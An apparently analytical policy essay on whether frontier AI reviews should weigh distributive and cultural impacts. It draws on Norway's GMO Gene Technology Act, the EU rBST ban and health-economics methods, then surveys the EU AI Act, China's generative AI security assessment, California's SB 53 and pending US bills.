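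Norway gave up very little with the ban, because the ministry knew of nobody there who wanted the living maize and expected no significant effect on consumers or industry. The reasoning was also selective, since Norway imports many ordinary crops grown with pesticides that its own farmers aren't allowed to use. Myskja and Myhr point out that the developers of maize 1507 intended farmers to grow it with glufosinate, whereas ordinary crops aren't designed for use with a particular pesticide. That gives the developers more responsibility for the spraying, but it doesn't change the risk to farmworkers who breathe in the spray.

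Similarly, if workers abroad label a frontier model's training data under conditions that would be illegal in the developer's own country, a reviewer could object even if the model is harmless to its users.

### What the Norwegian record shows

By June 2021 Norway had approved five GMOs, all carnations with a new colour, and had banned 13 that the EU had approved (ten plants, two vaccines and a test kit), according to *Public Consultation on Proposed Revisions to Norway's Gene Technology Act* (2021). The number of approvals depends on when they were counted. Heide gave 12 in 2012, mainly carnations, and Bioteknologirådet gives six carnation lines in 2026. Myskja and Myhr list the reasons for banning the ten plants.

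| Main reason for the ban | Plants | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic resistance genes that could spread to bacteria | 5 | 1997, 2012 |
| Spread of the plant or its new genes in nature | 4 | 2012, 2017 |
| Ethical objection | 1 | 2017 |

The authorities also noted a lack of social utility in all ten cases, but nine of the bans relied mainly on a danger to health or the environment. Myskja and Myhr argue that the boundary between these dangers and the wider criteria is blurred, because nobody can calculate how likely resistance genes are to spread, and they treat those cases as partly about sustainability. Even so, only maize 1507 was banned solely on the wider criteria. Heide, a senior adviser, acknowledged in 2012 that Norway had not used its socio-economic criteria "to any large extent" in decisions.

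One reason is that the assessors had little evidence. Companies wrote their applications for the EU, which did not require this information, and most never answered the Board's extra questions. Myskja and Myhr suggest that Norway was too small a market to justify the effort. Answering would also have meant accepting the questions as legitimate, which could have encouraged regulators in larger markets to ask them too.

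The one company that answered, a carnation producer, described new colours, local jobs and better wages, but gave no data comparing its flowers with unmodified ones. The Board replied that any successful carnation business would create jobs. In an earlier carnation case, in 2008, every Board member found that the flower offered no particular benefit to society, but 11 of 17 still recommended approval because it posed no risk.

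The criteria could also almost never help an applicant. Under its agreement with the EU, Norway can be stricter than the EU but can almost never approve what the EU has refused. Bioteknologirådet knows of no case in which a good result on the wider criteria swayed a decision towards approval.

Some products are missing from Norwegian shops for reasons other than the Act. For six years, four fish feed producers had an exemption to use processed material from 19 GM plants. They never used it because they feared that customers would buy less salmon.

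Developers of frontier models might also leave a small country's questions unanswered. But a reviewer with access to a model can gather some of the evidence directly, by counting how many tokens a text takes in each language or by recording the model's value profile. The Norwegian Board had no comparable way to learn how a crop would affect farmers in Brazil over twenty years.

### Testing Myskja and Myhr's argument

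Myskja and Myhr defend the Norwegian approach and want to extend it to gene-edited organisms. They start from the premise that food is unlike other products, because everyone needs it and it is part of a country's culture. Norway has long kept food production under public control, through cooperation between the state, farmers' organisations and the main producers. Patents on modified crops shift power from farmers and public institutions to the companies that own the patents. The public can therefore reasonably ask for evidence that a crop benefits society and does not harm future generations. A risk assessment cannot provide this evidence, because it does not cover ownership or slow changes in farming.

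They also see a contradiction in the industry's position. Developers say many gene-edited plants are so similar to ordinary ones that they need no special review, yet describe the technique as powerful and new enough to deserve patents.

The main objection Myskja and Myhr consider is that words like "sustainable" are vague and subjective, so officials can use them to reject whatever they dislike. Later evidence may also change an assessment. An assessor might reject a herbicide-tolerant soybean for lack of evidence, then learn years later that farmers who grew it ploughed less and lost less soil. Some values are also hard to compare. A gene drive, a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population, might eradicate malaria but wipe out a species of mosquito.

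Myskja and Myhr reply that safety assessment also requires judgement. Regulators have banned pesticides that they once allowed, and traffic laws weigh freedom of movement against human lives. Myskja and Myhr expect assessments to become more predictable with practice. They also do not think the work is slow or expensive, since assessors mostly reason from available information and can work alongside the risk analysis.

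The argument about patents is weaker than it looks, because a patent shows that an invention is new, but a new flower colour may change society very little. The reply about judgement is right that nobody can avoid judgement, but some judgements are more consistent than others. On maize 1507, the food safety bodies agreed, while the Board and the Environment Agency drew opposite conclusions from the same criteria.

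The wider assessments also cost little, partly because nobody collected new evidence. Bioteknologirådet reports that applicants usually supplied too little information for a proper assessment. The ten members who now want to abolish the criteria add that the Board found them very hard to apply consistently.

Myskja and Myhr limit their conclusion to Norway and countries with similar traditions, so their premise about food does not automatically apply to AI. Their concern about power applies more directly, because a few companies control the leading frontier models. A country that protects its language or schools as Norway protects its farming could make much the same argument about a model.

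### Reform since 2017

In 2017 the Board proposed relaxing the Act, partly to reduce the burden on applicants. After a consultation that drew 46 Norwegian responses, it decided to keep the wider assessments. *Public Consultation on Proposed Revisions to Norway's Gene Technology Act* criticises the final proposal for reducing broad social concerns to technical definitions.

The government-appointed Norwegian Public Committee on Gene Technology then reviewed the whole system in *Gene technology in a sustainable future* (2023). All eleven members supported keeping a wider assessment but wanted to replace the separate criteria with one test of ethical justifiability, based on four principles: utility, sustainability, fair distribution and transparency. They also agreed to exempt field trials. They disagreed about how far to relax the rules in general. Seven members favoured a major change, while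 four preferred to modernise the existing system.

The Norwegian government asked parliament to amend the Gene Technology Act in March 2025, in Klima- og miljødepartementet's *Endringer i genteknologiloven* (2025). Since October 2025 the authorities have been able to approve field trials without the wider assessment. In March 2026 they approved a trial of a blight-resistant potato, the first GMO field trial approved in the Act's 33 years. The approval suggests the criteria may have discouraged research, but it is only one trial, and Norway had received very few applications of any kind.

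By June 2026, ten of the Board's 15 members wanted to abolish the wider criteria. They argued that the criteria added little to the EU's safety review, made decisions unpredictable and held back useful research. Three of the ten had sat on the committee that supported a wider assessment in 2023. Myhr, who had joined the Board, was among the five who wanted to keep the criteria as a form of democratic control. All 15 agreed that if the criteria stay, they need clearer terms and more realistic demands for evidence.

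The EU has agreed to relax its rules for gene-edited plants. Aasen (2026), writing as the Board's chair in *Nye GMO-regler i EU*, says it is still unclear when or how the new rules will apply in Norway.

AI reviewers can learn only some lessons from this case. An application for a GM crop names a few traits and uses, whereas nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model. A fourteen-year review would be pointless for a model whose successor may appear within weeks. Once a model's weights are public, officials cannot recall it the way they can stop grain at a port.

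### Permission without a method

Many other countries allow a wider review of GMOs. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty adopted in 2000, covers trade in living GMOs. Article 26 lets governments consider socio-economic factors when they decide on imports, as long as they respect their other international obligations. The article is narrower than the Norwegian Act because these factors must arise from effects on biodiversity, especially its value to Indigenous and local communities.

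Binimelis and Myhr (2016), in *Inclusion and Implementation of Socio-Economic Considerations in GMO Regulations*, found 34 countries with socio-economic provisions in their biosafety laws. Eighteen reported no experience applying the provisions, 15 reported at least some, and information on Uruguay was missing. Most of the laws had no indicators or guiding questions, and very few specified a baseline. Only Argentina and France had designated a particular body to do the socio-economic assessment.

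A law that merely allows reviewers of frontier AI to consider social effects could easily go unused in the same way. Officials would need to know what to measure, what to compare it with and who is responsible.

### The fourth hurdle for a milk hormone

In the 1980s, Monsanto and other companies learned to make a cow's growth hormone in genetically modified bacteria. Injections of the product, recombinant bovine somatotropin (rBST), make a cow give more milk. European regulators judged veterinary medicines on their quality, safety and effectiveness. Critics of rBST wanted a "fourth hurdle", a test of whether society needed the product.

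Europe was already producing too much milk and had limited production with quotas since 1984. If each cow gave more milk but total production could not rise, farmers would need fewer cows. Critics expected small farms to suffer most. Companies objected that they could test a drug for safety but could not predict whether politicians would consider it necessary after years of development.

The EU never made social need a general requirement for medicines. Economic concerns still helped keep the cattle hormone rBST off the market for a decade, though they never became a formal criterion. The EU banned rBST temporarily in 1990 and extended the ban several times while the arguments about farming continued. In 1999 it made the ban permanent from 2000, citing the health and welfare of cows, after a scientific committee had linked the hormone to udder infections and foot problems.

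The United States assessed safety and economic effects separately. The Food and Drug Administration approved Monsanto's product in 1993 on the usual grounds of safety and effectiveness, and the White House published a study of the economic effects in early 1994. The study informed the public debate but could not change the approval.

The fourth hurdle had political force because people could see who might lose, but it was a poor basis for regulation because nobody had defined in advance how much need was enough. A frontier model developer would have the same complaint if a government introduced a test of social need after training had finished.

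The economic forecast was also unusually simple because a quota fixed the total amount of milk. No quota limits the amount of legal advice or software that people can buy, so higher productivity does not necessarily mean fewer lawyers or programmers.

### Culture in environmental review

Environmental reviews of dams, mines and pipelines have often covered social effects too. Binimelis and Myhr quote an American definition of social impacts that includes changes to the "norms, values, and beliefs" by which people understand themselves and their society, which is close to what cultural impact means for frontier AI. But under the federal rules of 1978, social or economic effects alone did not oblige an American agency to prepare an environmental impact statement, so culture mattered mainly when a project also changed the physical environment.

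A Canadian inquiry in the 1970s gave culture much more weight. The judge Thomas Berger examined plans for a gas pipeline through the Mackenzie Valley, in the north of the country. He held hearings in 35 communities, and Indigenous organisations received public money to prepare their evidence. Berger recommended a ten-year delay so that the government could settle Indigenous land claims first, and the pipeline did not go ahead. He had a specific route to examine, several years to do it, and witnesses who could explain how they used the land.

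The Akwé: Kon guidelines set out a procedure for this kind of participation. Member countries of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the parent treaty of the Cartagena Protocol, adopted them in 2004 for developments that may affect the sacred sites, lands or waters of Indigenous and local communities. The name is a Mohawk expression meaning "everything in creation".

Under the guidelines, a developer announces its plans, and the parties identify the communities the project may affect. They agree on how to record people's views, and they provide the money and the technical and legal help communities need to take part. A community should have a way to accept or oppose the project. The parties also plan for monitoring, compensation and appeals. The cultural part of the assessment covers sacred sites, customary law, traditional knowledge and customary uses of plants and animals. It also covers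 privacy, since a community may not want outsiders to record everything it knows.

The guidelines are voluntary, so they have an effect only where an authority chooses to use them. Finland's state forestry enterprise, Metsähallitus, used them to plan the management of the Hammastunturi wilderness area in the Sámi homeland, working with a group of Sámi representatives.

The approach works best when a project affects a particular place. A frontier model may affect everyone who speaks a language, including people scattered across many countries with no common representative. One community cannot accept or refuse a release for the others. But it could decide whether a developer may train on its recordings or sacred texts, and a developer could pay its members to help design the tests in their language.

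### Who gains from a new medicine

In health technology assessment, a public body examines whether a health service should pay for a treatment. Assessors often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. They also estimate how much health other patients would lose if the money went to this treatment instead of their care.

A standard analysis adds up a treatment's health gains and losses across the whole population, while distributional cost-effectiveness analysis also reports them for separate groups. Suppose a new treatment costs £12 million and produces 1,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), and the health service could otherwise gain one QALY for every £15,000 it spends. Funding the treatment would then deprive other patients of 800 QALYs. In this example, richer people are more likely to receive the treatment, while poorer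 people rely more on the services that lose funding.

| Group | QALYs gained from the treatment | QALYs lost elsewhere | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 120 | 220 | −100 |
| Second fifth | 160 | 190 | −30 |
| Middle fifth | 200 | 160 | +40 |
| Fourth fifth | 240 | 130 | +110 |
| Richest fifth | 280 | 100 | +180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | +200 |

The standard analysis would show the gain of 200 QALYs but not that the poorest two-fifths of the population would be worse off. Once decision-makers know both, they can consider whether the total gain justifies the greater inequality, sometimes using distributional weights.

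Health economists at the University of York demonstrated the method on bowel cancer screening in England, where people in poorer areas were less likely to take part. They compared a basic reminder for everyone with a more intensive one aimed at deprived and ethnically diverse neighbourhoods. The basic reminder produced more health in total, while the targeted one did more to reduce unfair differences. The best choice therefore depended on how much total health the NHS was willing to give up for greater equality.

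Assessors can use the method because they have a common unit, a known alternative and data on which groups have each disease. The health service also controls the budget from which both the gains and the losses come. A frontier model has no comparable budget, and its effects on wages, access to advice and the use of a language have no natural common unit. Reviewers can still estimate gains and losses for each group, but they should report different kinds of effects separately unless they can justify a way to combine them.

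## What laws and bills require

The main laws on frontier AI do not require officials to consider whether a new model benefits society, as Norway's Gene Technology Act does for genetically modified organisms such as carnations. The European Union, China and several American states require developers to assess their models, and some of these rules cover discrimination, political values or the groups that a system affects. Members of Congress have proposed bills that mention jobs, but none had become law by early December 2026.

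The table shows the main rules that governments have adopted so far.

| Rule | Impacts covered | Who assesses, and when | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | Large-scale harm from the most capable models | The developer, by the time of release | No approval needed, but the European Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| EU AI Act: fundamental rights | Harm to people's rights from one high-risk use | The organisation using the system, before first use, from December 2027 | None over the model |
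| China's generative AI measures | Political content, discrimination and other faults in a model's answers | The developer, then the authorities, before public launch | Yes |
| California's SB 53, with similar laws in New York and Illinois | Catastrophic risk | The developer, before or at release | None in SB 53 |
| White House accord | Companies' safety controls | Company safety teams and outside auditors | None, since the accord is voluntary |
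| US order on federal purchasing | Ideological neutrality of language models | The agency buying the model | None, but the agency can refuse to buy |

### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Such a risk must be specific to the models' high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale. It must also affect the EU market significantly, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

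"Society as a whole" is broad enough to include mass unemployment or the decline of a language. But the definition excludes many risks by requiring that they be specific to high-impact capabilities. A developer can argue that discrimination is excluded, for example, because a small, old model can also rank job applicants unfairly. The definition also covers only negative effects, so a developer following it would not have to count benefits such as cheap legal advice for tenants.

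The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission with comments from about a thousand participants. The first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks: cyberattack, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, large-scale discrimination, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a second list of risks that developers could consider. The final code of July 2025 requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation.

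The final code still covers social risks. Each signatory must identify other systemic risks, and the code's examples include risks to non-discrimination, privacy, economic security and democratic processes, as well as the concentration of power. The signatory then decides which of these its model poses at a systemic level. For those risks only, it must test the model, estimate the risk and compare it with criteria set in advance. A signatory that decides its model's effect on employment is not systemic can therefore address the subject briefly and skip these steps.

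Civil society groups objected during the drafting that this made the protection of fundamental rights optional. The best defence of the shorter list is that discrimination depends heavily on who uses a model and for what, and that other parts of the Act regulate those uses. That defence is reasonable for a bank's lending software but weaker for a chatbot that gives worse legal advice in Maltese than in German, because the developer is the one who can measure and correct the difference.

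The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Signatories send a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office by the time they release it, but do not have to wait for approval. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission how they do so.

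In separate provisions on creative work, the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of their training content. A translator may learn from the summary what kinds of books a developer used, but nobody has to assess how the model will affect translation as a profession.

### Fundamental rights impact assessments

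The AI Act's closest equivalent to a distributive assessment applies to organisations that use AI, not to those that build frontier models. Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. Companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must do the same.

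Suppose a city housing office wants to use a frontier model to help decide who qualifies for housing benefit. It would have to describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long, which groups the decisions are likely to affect, and what harm those groups could suffer. It would also have to explain how staff will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It would then send the results to the national authority that supervises the market, but would not need its permission to proceed.

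The housing office knows its tenants and its rules, so it can answer these questions much better than a developer in California. The assessment therefore avoids much of the difficulty of forecasting a general-purpose model's effects. But it happens after the model's release and covers one use at a time, and nobody adds up the effects of a thousand such uses. A private law firm that stops hiring trainees because of the same model would not have to do an assessment.

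The duty was due to start in August 2026, but in May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 as part of a wider delay to the rules on high-risk systems. Organisations can already use the list of questions as a template, but there is not yet a body of compulsory assessments to show how well it works.

### China's test of a model's answers

China tests the values in a model's answers and can keep the model from the public if it fails. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The company tests the model itself or hires a firm to do it, then submits the results to the regulator's provincial office. That office runs its own tests before the national office decides.

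The test comes from TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024 that became the basis for a national standard in force since November 2025. The document lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight, including calls to overthrow the state, obscenity and false information, are classed as breaches of "core socialist values". Nine concern discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief, region, sex, age, occupation and health. The other 14 include unfair competition, violations of privacy and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

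The developer has to build three banks of questions and test samples from them.

| Type of question | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

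The third bank exists because a model could otherwise pass by refusing to discuss any sensitive topic. It includes questions about China's political system, culture, customs, ethnic groups and history.

A model can pass the general test despite serious weaknesses in one area. The question bank must contain at least 50 questions on each kind of discrimination, or 450 out of 2,000. If a sample of 1,000 has the same mix, about 225 of its questions concern discrimination. A model could give unacceptable answers to 100 of these, or 44%, and still reach the 90% pass mark if all its other answers were acceptable. A reviewer who borrows the method should therefore set a separate pass mark for each subject.

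The test is a base-level evaluation that can show whether a model insults an ethnic minority, but not whether members of that minority get worse medical advice in their own language or speak it less because they use the model.

The regulator had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025, so the system has not prevented a large industry from developing. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), by the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, compared Chinese and foreign models' answers to 145 questions about Chinese politics. It found that the Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter and less accurate answers. CAISI, the American testing centre, reported in 2025 that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading official narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested.

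Neither result isolates the effect of the security assessment, because developers in China train their models partly on text that censors have already filtered and face penalties under other laws whether or not they take this test. Much less is known about whether the assessment has reduced discrimination. The Chinese system shows that a government can test thousands of answers before a release and act on the results. It also supports the objection that value tests invite political control.

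### State laws on catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

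Even very large economic losses fall outside this definition. Suppose a legal-advice model reduced the annual earnings of 100,000 junior lawyers by $20,000 each. Together they would lose $2 billion a year, twice the threshold, but the losses would not come from a single incident, lost wages are not property damage, and giving legal advice is not on the list.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, and to report on each new model before or when they release it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check it. One of the law's aims is to produce evidence for later policy. This approach could in principle extend to distributive impacts, because developers also hold much of the evidence on who uses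 a model and for which tasks, but SB 53 does not require them to disclose it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it cannot approve or block a release.

New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the legislature later brought its definition close to California's. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). These audits can make a company's claims more credible, but they will not reveal effects that a catastrophic-risk framework leaves out.

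*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of agreement on regulating frontier models by having developers implement and publish safety frameworks. Legislators have found it easier to agree on this than on a standard for AI's effects on society. The common definition makes it simpler for a developer to comply in several states, but it also means that a gap in California's definition is likely to reappear elsewhere.

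### The White House accord and federal purchasing

The federal government has relied mainly on agreements and on its power as a customer. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The deadlines the White House has since added concern safety management. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the six companies that promised to hire outside auditors also agreed to form internal safety teams by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of these steps requires a company to consider jobs, inequality or culture, though a company could ask its auditor to do so.

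The government also seems to have more control over releases than its voluntary schemes suggest. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) likewise describes a proposed licensing system as a formal version of what the administration already does. If the criteria are secret, outsiders can't tell whether economic or cultural effects ever influence a decision, and a developer that wanted to address those effects would not know what evidence to provide.

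The only federal rule that explicitly addresses a model's values is the July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology that distorts answers.

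In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts. Sellers mostly comply by supplying documents, such as a system card and an acceptable use policy, and by giving users a way to report biased answers. The rules don't specify test questions or a passing score. An agency can end the contract of a seller that doesn't comply, but the seller can still sell the same model to everyone else.

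The order therefore gives the government much less power than the Chinese assessment does, but both have a problem of definition. Officials can check whether an answer about wages is accurate, but there is no agreed neutral answer to whether a society should accept lower wages for some workers in return for cheaper services. The order has agencies judge whether a model is neutral instead of requiring a published value profile, and its own choice of example is political.

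### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

Three major proposals on frontier models are before Congress. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. None would override stronger state laws.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, began in July as a joint project of Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The July text defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as California does, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Independent organisations licensed by the government would assess developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (Office of Rep. Trahan,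 2026).

Unlike SB 53, the July text includes a model's benefits in the assessment. It defines an acceptable level of risk reduction as one at which the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. An assessor can therefore consider the benefits lost by holding back a useful model. But the definition doesn't distinguish between beneficiaries, so a model expected to save poor tenants $10 billion would have the same benefit as one expected to earn its developer's shareholders $10 billion. Job losses could not count against a model either, because the benefits are weighed only against catastrophic risk.

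Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three proposals, with no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. His press release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes it as oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. Of the three bills, the MONITOR Act would create the strongest formal power to stop a release.

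The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start. The sponsors' statement, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), cites threats to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security, but does not mention jobs, inequality or culture.

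The SAFE AI Act could still help workers, because it would let the government require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Slower growth would give law schools and employers more time to adapt. But the bill's purpose is to keep AI development under human control, so the government would have no reason to choose the pace that best suited workers.

Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills but do not describe any test of a model's effects on jobs, inequality or culture. Bills change as they pass through Congress, so anyone preparing for one of them should first check its definitions of risk and harm. A regulator with the power to block a release can normally do so only on grounds the law provides. If those grounds are limited to catastrophe, a separate report on distributive impact might inform the public but could not justify blocking the release.

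### Labour markets in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

An earlier Senate bill went further by including labour markets in a compulsory evaluation. In September 2025, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would create a Department of Energy programme to evaluate systems trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The programme would collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Most of the listed incidents are familiar hazards, such as loss of control and threats to infrastructure, but one is "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

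The bill's wording is hard for an evaluator to apply. The three items are joined by "and", so on a strict reading a model would have to erode all of them. The bill also doesn't say what makes a labour market healthy or what baseline to use. It calls for classified testing and for red teams, groups of experts who attack a model to find its weaknesses. A red team can find out whether a model will help a hacker, but not whether employers will stop hiring graduates. Many national biosafety laws also mention socio-economic effects without including a method for assessing them.

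Developers would have to take part and hand over materials on request, including the model's code, training data and weights. Those who released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. However, the bill gives the department no power to block a release because of a bad result, so a developer that had cooperated could release a model the day after it performed very badly in the tests.

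The bill would require the Energy Secretary to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days, including standards and licensing requirements. The recommendations would have to include an evaluation of whether the tested systems could threaten economic competition, "including in labor markets". Congress could then decide whether such a threat should be a reason to refuse a licence. The bill does not mention culture or require an assessment of which workers would gain or lose.

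### Shared gains as a condition

The most ambitious proposal on distribution, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended the halt. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill in March 2026.

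One condition would require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release, checking that they were safe and effective and did not threaten "the health and well-being of working families", privacy, civil rights or the future of humanity. Another would require the economic gains of AI and robotics to benefit workers as well as the owners of technology companies. The laws would need to include policies to prevent job losses from AI and to share the wealth that the companies create. Other conditions concern the data centres. For example, a new centre could not raise consumers' electricity bills, and affected communities could reject it.

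The bill treats approval and distribution as separate conditions. A reviewer might consider jobs when deciding whether a product threatens the well-being of working families, though the bill does not define that phrase. General laws, which could include taxes, would govern how the gains are shared. Kaplow and Shavell might partly favor this arrangement, since they prefer to redistribute through the tax system rather than through other rules, but they would be less sympathetic to a halt that blocks useful investment until the redistribution happens.

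The condition on jobs would be very hard to meet if Congress took it literally, because no policy can prevent every job loss from a technology without also preventing many uses of it. A future Congress would have to decide whether retraining, wage insurance or a lower rate of job losses was enough. Existing data centres could keep running under the bill, so a developer with enough computing power could release new models without any review until the required laws were in place.

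The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that this would prevent a race between countries to eliminate jobs. But the ban could deprive poorer countries of the hardware to run models that would help their people, and the bill requires no assessment of that effect.

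### Bills that collect labour data

Most congressional proposals on AI and work are much more modest. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found six bills between March 2025 and March 2026 that explicitly aimed to assess or address AI's effects on the workforce. They focused mainly on collecting better data and supporting training. GovAI questions whether some of the measurements are possible, because employers and officials may not be able to tell reliably which layoffs AI caused. It also doubts that training programmes could expand fast enough if the effects came quickly.

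One of the six, the U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, would have the Labor Department measure which tasks AI can automate or assist, and publish employment forecasts for different occupations with a range of uncertainty around each. The department would also hold a workshop for experts who disagree about AI's effects on work, including forecasters whose predictions are later scored for accuracy. They would examine the government's assumptions and rank which new data would be most useful. The Census Bureau would run a pilot tracking how workers move between occupations, covering at least 15 that matter for understanding AI's impact.

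Such information would give a pre-deployment reviewer a baseline for wages and employment and a record of how accurate past forecasts had been. But the forecasts would be about AI in general, so to learn what one release adds, the reviewer would also need to know how the new model differs from those already in use and how quickly employers are likely to adopt it.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from 2026, would require disclosure of mass layoffs related to AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft also contains a voluntary federal testing programme and would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. DLA Piper notes that the block could apply to the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would produce some information about people who lose their jobs after a release, but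 it would weaken state rules on what happens before one. Layoff reports would also miss firms that stop hiring junior staff without laying anyone off.

The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) focuses on how people use AI. Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced it in April, after the period that GovAI reviewed. AI companies and their large customers could give the Labor Department statistics on use by type of task, such as coding or translation, and by place and age group. A company's first submission would cover the previous two years, which could help researchers compare use before and after a release. The department would also set up a working group to improve public data on age and occupation, so that researchers could better see how AI affects people early in their careers.

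Participation would be voluntary, and federal agencies could not hold a refusal against a company. The data would be at least 91 days old when the department received it. The department would then combine the submissions and remove anything that could identify a company. If translators began losing work after a particular release, a researcher could use the database to see whether people were using AI for more translation, but not which company's model they were using.

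## What developers test and report

Most laws on frontier AI don't cover distributive and cultural impacts, so developers largely follow their own rules on what to examine before a release. Those rules mainly address catastrophic risks. Developers also publish some results on bias, costs and unequal performance, but usually in little detail.

### How OpenAI chooses which risks to track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company decides which dangers to test for. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research.

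The table applies the criteria to two hypothetical cases. In one, frontier models gradually reduce the earnings of five million office workers by an average of $40,000 a year. In the other, parents slowly stop speaking a small language to their children because AI tutors work much better in English.

| Criterion | What it requires | Loss of earnings | Decline of a language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to the harm | Met | Met |
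| Measurable | Tests of the model that closely track the potential for harm | Not met | Not met |
| Severe | Harm on the scale that OpenAI defines | Possibly met | Not met |
| Net new | Harm that people could not cause at this scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Probably met | Doubtful |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly repair | Not met | Probably met |

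The office workers together lose $200 billion a year, which is severe if lost wages count as economic damage. OpenAI does not say whether they do, or whether to subtract what employers and customers save. In 2021 employers could already send work abroad or buy simpler software, but probably not on this scale. The case fails on measurability because a test can show which tasks a model performs, but not whether employers will cut jobs. It also fails because the losses build up over years, which gives a government time to retrain or compensate people.

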